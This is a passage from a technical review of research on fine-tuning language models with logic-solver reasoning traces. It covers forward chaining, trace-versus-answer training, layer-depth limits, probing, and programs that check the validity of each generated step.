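| Natural language | 67.5 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Structured symbols | 63.2 | 59.7 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Filtered symbols | 66.7 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Direct symbols | 52.8 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |

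Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in which English traces carry over better to new kinds of problems and symbolic traces yield cleaner steps. The first claim is well supported, since English training gave both models their best Multi-LogiEval scores, perhaps because their earlier training was mostly on ordinary language. The second holds mainly for structured symbols, which gave almost twice as many fully atomic solutions as English for Llama and more than twice as many for Qwen. English produced more valid steps than structured symbols for Llama (40.9% to 35.0%) but fewer for Qwen (27.6% to 35.3%).

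Symbols also appeared to help Llama with long proofs. On FLD problems that need 16 to 19 steps, more than any in training, it scored 62.5% after training on filtered symbols and 58.5% on structured ones, compared with 46.0% on English. But Qwen did best after English training, scoring 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for filtered symbols and 34.0% for structured ones.

Small differences in the FLD scores deserve little weight, because the published figures are not quite consistent. The test has 200 problems in each of five depth bands, plus 100 whose answer is "unknown". Averaged over the five bands, Llama scores 71.3% with structured symbols and 63.3% with English. No result on the other 100 problems could bring these averages to the published overall scores of 63.2% for structured symbols and 67.5% for English, so it isn't clear which style was better on FLD.

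The shares of fully valid solutions look low partly because one invalid step is enough to disqualify a solution. If each step had an independent 91.5% chance of being valid, only about 41% of ten-step solutions would be valid throughout. Errors in judging the steps could also lower the shares. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, to assess validity and atomicity, and found it more than 98% accurate on 200 steps that they checked by hand. With an error rate of 2% per step, it would still reject about 18% of flawless ten-step solutions if all the errors were false alarms.

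Even so, the differences are too large for judging errors to explain. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length, answered 77.3% of the FLD problems correctly when given worked examples, but only 13.1% of its solutions had no invalid step. The small Llama model trained on English traces was less accurate but produced three times as many fully valid solutions. Training on written proofs evidently teaches a model to write proofs, which is a separate skill from answering more problems correctly.

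### What fine-tuning changed inside the models

A model trained on traces might also get better at working out the answer before it has written the steps. Zhou and colleagues looked for this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. They took FLD problems of 10 to 20 steps, fed the model the proof up to a given step, and trained a probe to predict the final answer from the last layer's state. They counted the steps remaining when the probe first got the answer right, so a higher number means that the model's state reveals the answer earlier.

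Fine-tuning hardly changed this score. The original Llama scored 8.0, and the versions fine-tuned on the four styles scored between 8.5 and 9.7. Qwen scored 8.6 before fine-tuning and between 8.2 and 8.6 after it. Zhou and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly improves how the models generate steps and does little to help them predict the answer early.

The comparison before and after training is more informative than the scores themselves. A score of 8 does not establish that the models knew the answer eight steps before the end, because the paper defines the measure in two ways. The main text requires the probe to stay right from that point on, whereas the appendix takes the first step at which it switches from wrong to right. A probe that guessed at random would make such a switch after about four steps on average, when most of a long proof remains.

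Another probe tested whether the model's state distinguishes steps that can be derived now from steps that only become derivable later. Forward chaining has to make a similar distinction in each round. Llama's score rose from 32.0 to 51.5 after English training and by less with the symbolic styles, while Qwen's stayed at about 44 in every case. Llama's state therefore seems to hold more information about which step can come next after training, but the probe can't show whether the model uses that information to write the step.

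### Traces from existing solvers

Researchers can also take traces from existing logic software, though most such programs report only the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) altered the solver to get around this in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*. At the time, researchers commonly tried to improve a model's logic by having it translate the question into formal notation and pass that to a solver. The answer was reliable if the translation was, but smaller models often produced translations that the solver could not read. On ProofWriter, a dataset of facts and rules in simple English, only 17% of the translations by the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna would run.

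Their system, LoGiPT, is a language model trained to imitate the solver so that it can answer without one. They used Pyke, a forward-chaining program written in Python, as the solver and changed its source code to record each action. Pyke's rules contain variables, as in "if x is blue and quiet, then x is green", so the trace records more than the layout of Lazić and colleagues does. It shows when Pyke starts or finishes a rule, when it assigns a value to a variable or releases that value, and whether a derived fact is new.

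In one example, Pyke applies that rule to Dave and derives that he is green. It immediately goes back to an earlier rule about green, white people and derives that Dave is nice. It then returns to the rule it started with and tries Fiona, who is blue but not known to be quiet, so nothing follows. The trace includes this failed attempt and ends with a list of everything derived. The query comes after that list because the right answer in ProofWriter may be "unknown", which takes the whole run to justify.

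To produce the training data, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the problems for Pyke and discarded any translation that would not run. A translation that misstated the problem but still ran would pass this filter and give a valid derivation from the wrong rules. They obtained 41,433 examples from ProofWriter and have released their data and several models on Hugging Face.

The best of their three models, a version of CodeLlama, scored 89.5% on the hardest ProofWriter problems. GPT-4 scored 68.1% with written reasoning and 79.7% with a solver. Before training, the CodeLlama model could translate only 0.33% of the problems into usable notation. These results are from 2023, and GPT-4 is no longer a strong baseline, but they showed that a fairly small model could learn a solver's procedure from its log.

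The method did less well in the FineLogic comparison. Llama trained this way had the best score of the Llama versions compared on FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems, but only 5.2% of its solutions were valid at every step. A mismatch between the solver and the test may partly explain this. According to *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), Pyke supports only simple connectives such as "and", "or" and "implies", and its forward chaining gives no examples of the proofs by contradiction that FLD requires.

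*FOL-TRACES* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) used a solver to generate the problems as well as the steps. The dataset has 7.4 million training examples and 3.5 billion tokens. A program builds a random formula from "and", "or", "not" and "implies", then simplifies it one step at a time with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For instance, ¬(P ∨ Q) ∧ ¬P becomes (¬P ∧ ¬Q) ∧ ¬P, and then ¬P ∧ ¬Q. A language model supplies meaningful names, such as "Sunny(x)" for P.

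SymPy makes each change by a rule of logic, so the steps should be correct. But each line is meant to be equivalent to the one before, and there is no query to prove, so the steps are not forward chaining. Equivalence is also a lenient test for model-written steps, because a line that repeated the previous one would pass.

The five models that Lee and colleagues tested still did poorly on the task. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, supplied a correct last step for 76% of the chains, but got the last two steps right for only 40%. Lee and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on the dataset. When judging whether unseen formulas were true or false, it scored 76% on the simplest group and 92% on the most complex. A procedure that works through a formula piece by piece should do worse on long formulas, so the model may have learned a shortcut.

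The same approach extends to ordinary computer programs, whose runs are also sequences of exact steps. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million narrated program runs. Here a language model writes each trace, and software compares the reported values with those from a real execution. Chen and colleagues discarded traces that failed the comparison or exceeded 8,000 tokens. They first had the values written in JSON, but turned them back into prose because models trained on the JSON version produced malformed output on other tasks.

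Training on TracePile raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 5.3% to 45.6% on RuleTaker, a set of problems with facts and if-then rules in English. Most of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, since guessing between the two possible answers would score far more than 5.3%. When both versions of the model were also trained to follow general instructions, the gain was only 5.5 percentage points, from 61.5% to 67.0%.

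## Training on traces compared with training on answers alone

A model trained on traces learns to predict everything the solver wrote, rather than only the final answer. In controlled comparisons, training on traces usually gives much more accurate answers than training on answers alone, especially on problems generated differently from those in training. The advantage shrinks when a model has many layers and has also been trained to answer directly. When traces are very long, training on them can make answers less accurate than training on answers alone.

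### The training objective

Write x for the question and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens that follow it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the negative log-likelihood of those tokens:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

A term is close to zero when the model gives the correct next token a probability close to 1. The model reads the question, but the loss has no terms for predicting it, which is what researchers mean by masking the question out. With a trace, the loss has two parts:

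loss = −log p(trace | x) − log p(answer | x, trace)

Training on answers alone uses a single term, −log p(answer | x).

In the running example with the query D, "yes" is one of about 36 tokens after the question, so nearly all of the loss is on the derivation. Given the trace, the answer is easy to predict because the last list of facts includes D. But the model does not have to use that list, since any other method that predicts "yes" equally well gives the same loss.

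Masking the question leaves out loss that training cannot remove. In the data of György and colleagues, for example, the first name in a question is chosen at random from 150, so the average loss on it cannot fall below ln 150, about 5.0. The evidence that predicting the question does harm is weaker, since Lazić and colleagues saw this harm only in initial experiments and give no figures.

Training on traces also creates a mismatch with later use. During training, the model continues partial traces that the solver wrote, so every earlier line is correct. After training, it continues its own text, so a wrong line becomes part of the input for every line after it.

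### One step instead of many

György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on rule-priority problems, once with traces and once with answers alone, and tested both versions on rule-priority and label-priority problems. The version trained with traces scored 1.0 on the rule-priority problems and 0.999 on the label-priority ones. They show the other version's results only in a graph, and describe accuracy on both kinds of problem as much better with traces.

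Vompa and Tammet report a similar comparison with smaller, eight-layer models trained on rule-priority problems with up to 30 propositions and depths up to 6. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on new problems within the same limits. In the last two rows, every position in the question can draw information from every other position, rather than only from earlier ones.

| Training | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
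|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| Traces | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Answers alone, question visible in both directions | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| Traces, question visible in both directions | 99.5 | 93.0 |

The answer to half the problems is yes, so an accuracy of 56.8% is little better than guessing. The models trained on answers alone had learned something that works on rule-priority problems but on hardly any others. Training on traces closed most of the gap between the recipes, though less of it than in György and colleagues' larger model.

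György and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in the task. A model that answers directly has to carry out all the rounds of forward chaining inside its layers, and its only feedback is whether the final verdict was right. A model trained on traces has to learn a single step: find a rule whose premises are all in the current list of facts and add its conclusion. A problem with 15 derivations provides 15 examples of this step. The step is also the same in both recipes, because checking whether a rule's premises are in the list does not depend on how the generator chose the rules.

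Shortcuts within the step are still possible. For instance, a model might check only two premises of a three-premise rule, which would often work because the third is often known too. György and colleagues say only that teaching the algorithm changes which shortcuts, if any, the model learns. Answer accuracy cannot confirm their explanation, because models sometimes improve even when trained on corrupted traces.

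### Why 99.9% is not exact

The test used 2,048 randomly generated problems, so a score of 0.999 means between one and three wrong answers. For most purposes this would count as solved. György and colleagues hold deduction to a stricter standard, exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. Ordinary machine learning tries to make the average error small, where the average is over problems x from some distribution μ:

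average error = E[error(x)], with x drawn from μ

Exact learning looks at the worst case instead:

worst-case error = the largest error(x) over all well-formed x

If error(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single wrong answer makes the worst-case error 1. The label-priority mistakes also cast doubt on the perfect rule-priority score. Either recipe can produce any problem, so the ones the model got wrong could also appear in rule-priority data, though less often. At the 95% confidence level, 2,048 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.15%.

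More random testing may not reveal whether a model has learned the right rule. György and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of numbers, one that says yes if the left number is larger and another that also says yes if they are equal. With 20-bit numbers, the rules disagree on only about one pair in a million. A learner that has never seen an equal pair cannot distinguish the rules, yet either choice would be more than 99.9999% accurate. They prove that, for at least one of the two rules, any learner given fewer than about 524,000 random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to learn it exactly.

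High accuracy on both recipes is therefore good evidence that a forward-chaining model has learned a reliable approximation of the algorithm, but weak evidence that it has learned the algorithm itself.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The explanation above concerns what training finds. Complexity theory supplies a separate argument, about what a transformer could compute with any weights at all.

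Deciding whether a query follows from facts and Horn rules is a P-complete problem. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, and a problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A well-designed program can solve a Horn problem in time proportional to the problem's length, but the work is hard to do in parallel. A method that solved all Horn problems in a few successive stages, however many operations it performed at once, could do the same for everything in P, and complexity theorists generally believe that this is impossible.

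A transformer works in this parallel way. It processes all positions of the text at once, passing them through a fixed number of successive layers however long the question is. Vompa and Tammet cite a 2023 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that, under standard assumptions, such a model cannot solve every Horn problem. Widening the layers would help little, because in the worst case the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

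Writing steps removes the limit because each token goes back into the model as input. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs through its layers 1,000 times in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in later work that this increases what a transformer can compute, and that a polynomial number of steps is enough for every problem in P. Forward chaining needs few steps by this standard, because a problem with N propositions allows at most N derivations. For each derivation, the model only has to find a rule that applies, which it can do by checking all the rules at once.

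The theory concerns the hardest problems as their size grows without limit, so it does not predict failure on any particular dataset. With hand-set weights, the model of Zhang and colleagues solved every problem up to depth 10 using one layer per round. Some kinds of Horn problem need far fewer layers than rounds. For example, suppose the only fact is A and the rules are "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and "if D then E". Forward chaining needs four rounds to reach E. A model could instead merge neighbouring rules, obtaining "if A then C" and "if C then E" in one pass and "if A then E" in the next. Each pass doubles the number of original rules that a merged rule spans, so ten passes would cover a chain of 1,024 rules.

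Merging works badly when rules have several premises, because the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. Vompa and Tammet's results fit this account. On rule-priority problems of depth 6, a four-layer model answered 92% correctly when every rule had one premise, but only 60% when every rule had three. An eight-layer model, which had enough layers to use a separate one for each round, scored 95% with one premise and 81% with three.

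### Direct answering in deeper models

A model with enough layers should then be able to answer directly as well as it does with written steps, on problems up to some depth, if training finds suitable weights. Vompa and Tammet tested this with models of 8 to 128 layers. They trained each model both to answer directly and to write out the steps, using rule-priority problems of depth 6 or less, including the pairs with opposite answers.

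Their joint objective, which they call corrective, gives each question two continuations, the bare answer and the trace followed by the answer. Each continuation can attend to the question but not to the other continuation, so the model cannot copy the bare answer from the trace. The loss covers both continuations, and the same layers have to produce both. At test time, the model can answer with or without the trace. The table shows accuracy in per cent on label-priority problems with up to 30 propositions.

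| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Trace, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Trace, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

On problems up to depth 6, direct answering and answering with a trace become almost equally accurate as models gain layers. Vompa and Tammet also applied a stricter test, which required direct answering to stay within one percentage point of trace accuracy at each of these depths, both in a given model and in every model with more layers. Models met it from 48 layers on label-priority problems and from 16 on rule-priority problems. At depths 7 to 12, which training did not cover, traces were still 5 points more accurate even with 128 layers. The dip at 96 layers suggests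 that chance differences between training runs change accuracy on these problems by several points, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

Neither a larger model nor longer training closed the gap between training on answers alone and training on traces. Vompa and Tammet tried eight-layer models with up to 16 attention heads (the units that search the text in parallel within a layer) instead of 4. The best of these trained on answers alone scored 93.0% on label-priority problems of depth 6 or less. Training the original model for four times as long raised its score only from 85.7% to 87.2%.

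Adding layers did not help models trained only on answers. With everything else the same, they scored 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. The 32-layer model trained with the joint objective scored 99.6% on the same problems, also without writing a trace at test time. Much of the benefit of traces on these problems therefore comes from training on them, not from the extra computation of writing them out.

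This supports the idea that the model learns a single step and reuses it. Vompa and Tammet found further support by applying one layer eight times instead of stacking eight different layers, which forces the model to use the same operation in each round. This version averaged 95.9% when answering directly on label-priority problems up to depth 6, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary stack. The improvement appeared only when the layers included feed-forward blocks, a standard component that the models in the table lack. Both versions scored 63.4% on problems of depth 7 to 12, so learning a reusable step did not produce a procedure that works at every depth.

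Adding layers makes training slower. An eight-layer model took about 12 hours to train on one Nvidia A100 processor, while the 128-layer model took around two weeks. A small model that writes a trace reaches the same accuracy on many problems by running its few layers repeatedly.

### Looking for derived facts inside the network

If a model carries out forward chaining inside its layers, it should at some point represent that C follows, even when the query is D. Vompa and Tammet looked for such intermediate results with a probe. The difficulty is that the same information can point in different directions at different layers, so a test that fits the last layer may fail on earlier ones. They dealt with it in three steps:

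1. For each layer, find the rotation R that best aligns its internal vectors H with those of the last layer, H′, by minimising ‖HR − H′‖ on a sample of training problems.
2. Apply this rotation to the vectors from new problems.
3. Score each rotated vector with the weights that the model itself uses to choose between "provable" and "unprovable".

This probe uses the model's own output weights and fits only the rotation, whereas most probes are newly trained classifiers, which might pick up patterns the model doesn't use. It can also be applied to every token in the question, not just the query. In the running example, it would test whether the probe classifies the vectors at C as provable and those at E and F as unprovable.

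Vompa and Tammet scored the probe's readings against the solver's results using F1, which falls when the probe misses provable propositions or wrongly reports others as provable. On label-priority problems up to depth 6, the score was higher for models with more layers. The probe could thus read more of the intermediate results across the question in these models, as one would expect if they were working through the derivation.

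They also tracked the reading for the query from layer to layer in an eight-layer model. With one premise per rule, the reading settled after about log₂ d layers for a problem of depth d, which fits merging rules. With three premises per rule, it took about d layers, which fits forward chaining. A depth-6 problem would need about 3 layers by merging rules and 6 by forward chaining.

Neither forward chaining nor merging rules explains all the results. Forward chaining needs only 6 layers at depth 6, but direct answering did not fully match traces on label-priority problems until the model had 48 layers. Merging could explain some of the extra computation, but merging "if A then B" and "if B then C" does not mark B as provable, and the probe found more provable intermediate results in deeper models. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the models may learn a mixture of methods. They did not test whether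 altering the intermediate results changed the answer, so the probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

### When the trace becomes the problem

A weakness of traces also appeared in models with more layers. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Vompa and Tammet's 128-layer model as the test problems become larger, deeper or both. The model trained only on problems with up to 30 propositions and depths up to 6.

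| Test problems | Up to 30 propositions, depth 0–6 | Up to 30, depth 7–12 | Up to 60, depth 0–6 | Up to 60, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority, direct | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 88.9 |
| Rule-priority, trace | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 81.0 |
| Label-priority, direct | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.9 | 78.0 |
| Label-priority, trace | 99.9 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 83.0 |

Greater depth alone hurts direct answering more than it hurts traces. Greater size alone hurts traces more, and on the large, deep rule-priority problems direct answering scores almost 8 points higher. Trace length may explain this. A problem with 30 propositions can have up to 30 derivations even at depth 6, because several can belong to the same round, so the model was trained on fairly long traces. With 60 propositions, a trace can be twice as long, and each additional line is another chance for error.

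*Boule or Baguette?* studies the effect of length directly, using pretrained models and a wider range of logic. Its dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million propositional statements written in the proof language Lean. The traces record a proof search that tries options in a fixed order and backtracks from dead ends, so they are not forward-chaining traces. The researchers fine-tuned some models to write out the search before saying whether the statement is true, and others to answer immediately. They trained the models on proofs up to the median length for each type of problem and tested them on longer ones.

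The title refers to the shape of the problem space. A "boule", a round loaf, is broad and shallow, with many different statements of each size and relatively short searches. A "baguette" has fewer kinds of statement relative to the length of the search. PITA has two types of each:

- **Full:** any propositional formula, which makes this the broadest type.
- **Imply:** formulas that use only "if … then", also broad.
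- **Or:** statements of the form "if p, then q₁ or q₂ or …", which are true if p is on the list, as half of those generated are. This is the narrowest type.
- **Pigeonhole:** variations on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. These need the longest searches, and proofs of the principle can be exponentially long.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder in per cent. All results are for the 32-billion-parameter version except those on the pigeonhole problems, where the researchers could only train models of up to 7 billion parameters. The last column shows how often the model reached the 32,000-token limit without answering, which counted as an error.

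| Problems | Direct | Trace | Trace without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Imply | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Or | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Traces raised accuracy on the broad types and lowered it on the narrow ones, in both the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. With or without traces, the models were highly accurate on proofs no longer than those in training, so the differences come from the greater length of the test proofs.

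The large advantage on Imply is partly due to a difference in labels between training and test. In the training problems 99% of the statements were true, compared with 14.3% in the test. A model could do very well in training by always answering "true", and the direct model recognised only 27% of the false test statements. If true and false statements count equally, direct answering scores 59.1% and traces score between 66.6% and 69.6%, depending on which statements the unfinished traces belonged to. This reduces the advantage of traces from 42 points to between 7.5 and 10.5.

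The Or problems hardly need a trace, since attention can look for p in the list in a single step. Writing out a search makes the output longer without making the task easier. On the pigeonhole problems, most of the trace model's errors were failures to finish, but even when it finished, it was right only about 72% of the time, compared with 83.4% for direct answering.

A further experiment tested whether writing traces helps a model that has already learned from them. The researchers continued training such a model on either bare answers or traces, keeping the number of tokens it had to predict roughly equal. Median accuracy on Full was 69% for direct answering and 82% for traces, and on Imply it was 30% and 57%. On broad problems, writing traces therefore brought a benefit beyond that of having learned from them. This differs from Vompa and Tammet's result up to depth 6, but their models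 practised both tasks together from the start and did not face longer problems in that comparison. Direct answering was still more accurate on Or (100% against 96.5%) and, for a smaller model, on pigeonhole problems (48% against 2%). Each median comes from only four or five runs.

*Boule or Baguette?* also analyses a simpler task with a similar reversal. The task has B separate chains of D symbols each, and a one-layer model has to determine whether two symbols belong to the same chain. The model is trained on pairs that are close together and tested on pairs further apart. In the trace version, it first lists all the other symbols in the second symbol's chain.

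This model receives no information about the order of its inputs, so listing the whole chain makes a distant pair equivalent to a close one with the symbols rearranged. A model that is perfect on the training pairs is therefore also perfect on the test pairs, regardless of the number of chains. When the model answers directly, its accuracy on distant pairs falls roughly in proportion to 1/B².

Longer chains favour direct answering. When chains double in length, a direct model needs about twice the width, but a trace model needs about four times the width because the useful information becomes a smaller part of a longer text. The researchers present this as a parallel to what large models do, not an explanation of it. Their work also bears on where a forward-chaining trace should end. The model did much worse on distant pairs when its list stopped at the first symbol of the pair than when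 it wrote out the whole chain. A shorter trace is therefore not always easier to generalise from, even when length eventually causes the failures.

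## Checking a generated trace step by step

A program can find the faulty lines in a trace by replaying it against the problem. It doesn't have to search for the rule used at each step, because the trace gives it. Replaying is also fairer than comparing the trace with the solver's own, since valid traces can apply the rules in different orders.

### The checker

For the layout of Lazić and colleagues, the checker reads the facts, rules and query from the question and keeps a set S of the facts that the trace has reached so far. It works as follows:

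1. Set S to the facts in the question.
2. At each list of facts, check that the list matches S, in any order.
3. At each rule, check that the question contains it.
4. Check that S contains all of the rule's premises.
5. Check that the new fact is the rule's conclusion, and add it to S.
6. At the end of the trace, check that it was right to stop. Either S must contain the query, or no rule in the question may have all its premises in S and its conclusion outside S.
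7. Check that the answer is yes if S contains the query and no if it doesn't.

When a check fails, the checker records the fault and continues from what the model wrote. It adds a new fact to S even if the model invented the rule, and it replaces S with the model's list if the two differ. The checker can then check each later step given the earlier ones, and the answer check still measures whether the answer agrees with the trace after a mistake.

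A trace is valid if it passes the checks on lists, rules, premises and new facts. If it also passes the checks on stopping and on the answer, the answer must be correct, because forward chaining is sound and complete. However, a model can also reach the correct answer through a faulty trace.

### Three faulty traces

Here are three traces of the running example, each with one fault in bold. They begin with the same four lines.

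| Line | Invented rule (query F) | Missed deduction (query D) | Contradictory answer (query D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts: A B. | Facts: A B. | Facts: A B. |
| 2 | If A and B then C. | If A and B then C. | If A and B then C. |
| 3 | New fact: C. | New fact: C. | New fact: C. |
| 4 | Facts: A B C. | Facts: A B C. | Facts: A B C. |
| 5 | **If C then E.** | **Answer: no.** | If C then D. |
| 6 | New fact: E. | | New fact: D. |
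| 7 | Facts: A B C E. | | Facts: A B C D. |
| 8 | If E then F. | | **Answer: no.** |
| 9 | New fact: F. | | |
| 10 | Facts: A B C E F. | | |
| 11 | Answer: yes. | | |

In the trace with the invented rule, the checker rejects line 5 because it applies a rule that isn't in the question. It accepts every other line. The step that uses "If E then F" passes because that rule is in the question and E is already in the list. The final "yes" agrees with the last list, so one bad line produces a wrong answer even though every later line passes.

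The trace with the missed deduction contains only correct steps, but it stops while "if C then D" still applies. Only the stopping check detects this. Its answer agrees with the last list but is wrong. In the remaining trace, the derivation is correct and complete, but the answer contradicts it.

How easily a human reader would notice a fault depends on what else the reader has to look at:

| Fault | What the reader needs |
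|---|---|
| A premise is missing from the list above the rule | The trace alone |
| The new fact is not the rule's conclusion | The trace alone |
| A later list loses or gains a fact | The trace alone |
| The answer contradicts the last list | The trace and the query |
| The first list differs from the facts in the question | The trace and the facts |
| The rule is not in the question | The trace and the rules |
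| The trace stops while a rule still applies | The trace and the rules |

Someone who saw only the trace with the invented rule would think it was a sound proof of F. Stopping too early takes the most work to find by hand, because the reader has to go through every rule in the question, while finding an invented rule takes only one search through the list.

### Invented and missed deductions

If the answer agrees with the trace, a wrong answer indicates what kind of fault the trace contains. A wrong yes means the last list includes a query that does not follow from the problem, so the trace must have added an unsupported fact. A wrong no means a provable query is absent from the last list, so the trace must have missed or lost a deduction, or dropped a fact given in the question. This works because Horn rules only add facts. With negation, an invented fact could also block a conclusion and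 cause a wrong no.

Vompa and Tammet counted hallucinated and missed deductions in the traces of models trained on rule-priority problems and tested on label-priority ones. They call a deduction "hallucinated" if the premises do not support it, either because the model invented the rule or because it applied a real rule whose premises were not all known. The checker above treats these two cases separately. A missed deduction is a provable fact that the model fails to derive.

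The charts show the error counts without totals. Hallucinated deductions were the more common of the two kinds of error in models trained without the pairs of problems with opposite answers. Letting every position in the question draw information from every other reduced both kinds, but hallucinations were still more common. Training on the pairs reduced hallucinations and left the two kinds about as common as each other.

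The shortcuts in rule-priority data may explain this. A model that treats a large number of rules as evidence for a yes answer might tend to write derivations that reach the query even when the rules don't allow them. Vompa and Tammet did not test this explanation.

Later training can also change the mix of errors. Vompa and Tammet trained their best models further with two forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. GRPO, a widely used method, left the mix largely unchanged. FlowRL, which aims to preserve a variety of successful solutions, shifted the errors towards missed deductions, and its models were less accurate than the originals on deeper proofs.

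### Valid steps in the wrong direction

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), an earlier attempt to grade written reasoning by program, found a different main source of error. It introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset of problems about invented categories. A problem might contain "Every vumpus is a numpus" and ask whether Alex, who is a zumpus, is hot. Every rule has one premise, and the proofs take one, three or five rule applications. Because a simple grammar generates the sentences, a parser can translate a model's written steps back into logical formulas and check them.

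Saparov and He classified each step in three ways:

- **Validity:** A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens, the only inference that the model's worked examples used. It is broadly valid if it needs another sound inference, such as combining "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid.
- **Atomicity:** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one inference. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
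- **Utility:** A step is misleading if its premises belong to the intended proof but its conclusion does not.

Of several OpenAI models given eight worked examples, only the strongest, a version of InstructGPT, did better than chance. On the five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one is slightly off, but clearly most steps were valid. Even so, the model's accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance when the question listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

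The proofs failed mostly because the model chose poorly among valid steps. Its first departure from the intended proof was usually a valid but misleading step, whereas for smaller models it was more often an invalid or skipped step. The longer the model stayed away from the intended proof, the less likely it was to return.

The problem about Alex shows how one such step can lead to worse ones. The model correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus. The next step should have used the rule "Every dumpus is not hot", but the model used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" and went on to derive that Alex is a numpus. No rule in the question starts from numpuses, and the model invented one, "Numpuses are jompuses", which led it back to the fact that Alex is a zumpus. It then derived that Alex is feisty and answered "True" to whether Alex is hot, an answer that does not follow even from the steps it had written.

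Deriving that Alex is a vumpus would not be an error in a forward-chaining trace, so training on whole runs removes the need for the kind of planning that InstructGPT failed at. Saparov and He also showed InstructGPT worked examples of longer, depth-first searches, which explore one branch and backtrack from dead ends, but this did not help. Its proof accuracy was 55%, compared with 54.5% with the ordinary examples.

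Saparov and He score whole proofs leniently. A proof counts as correct if valid steps lead to the conclusion, even if the trace also contains invalid ones. The most permissive version also allows steps to skip ahead, and the published procedure accepts any sentence that follows from the question in any number of steps, so a "proof" consisting only of the right conclusion would pass. Saparov and He found that this version correlated best with answer accuracy and inferred that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. But a score that accepts a correct conclusion without any steps will correlate with answer accuracy partly by construction.

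The number of bad steps also depends on how the checker handles mistakes. The checker described earlier adds an unsupported fact to S and continues, so it finds one bad step out of three in the trace with the invented rule. Saparov and He's procedure builds only on conclusions it can prove, so it would reject both the step to E and the step from E to F, giving two bad steps out of three.

The results are from 2022 and no longer indicate what language models can do, but later work has kept the general approach. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), an extension called PrOntoQA-OOD covers a complete set of deduction rules and proofs that combine them. FineLogic uses similar categories. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) scores answers separately from "faithfulness to reasoning strategy", which it assesses by analysing the model's output with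 spaCy, a language-processing program. The term therefore refers to the written reasoning, not the computation behind the answer.

### When the model has never seen a name

A model can produce an invalid trace just because a proposition's name is a token that never occurred in its training. Lazić and colleagues studied this by training small ten-layer models on forward-chaining traces and reserving 100 tokens only for tests.

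Two traces that they print show how the failure looks. In both, the only unseen name belongs to the query, written here as U:

- The question gives the fact "enchanting" and the rule "if enchanting then U", so one step proves the query. The model instead writes "if enchanting then perfect" and later "if enchanting then ugliest". Neither rule exists. It also applies a real rule to "perfect", finds nothing more to derive and answers no.
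- The question gives U as one of five facts, so the query needs no derivation. The model copies the other four facts, leaves out U, derives nothing and answers no.

The checker rejects the false rules in one trace and the incomplete list in the other. The answers still agree with the traces, because U is in neither final list. A reader without the question would not notice either error. Lazić and colleagues found that most mistakes on such problems were answers of "no" when the correct answer was "yes", as expected if the model could not write the query's name.

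This makes accuracy hard to interpret. Half the answers are yes, so a model that never derives an unseen query and always answers no would score 50%, the same as random guessing, even though it makes the same mistake every time.

### Why the vectors of unseen names collapse

A transformer represents each token k by a vector Wₖ. To predict the next token, it computes a vector φ from the text so far and gives each token the score φ · Wₖ. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

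p(k) = exp(φ · Wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φ · Wⱼ)

Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others. A token that never occurs in training is never correct, so its score only goes down. This is one reason the model avoids writing U.

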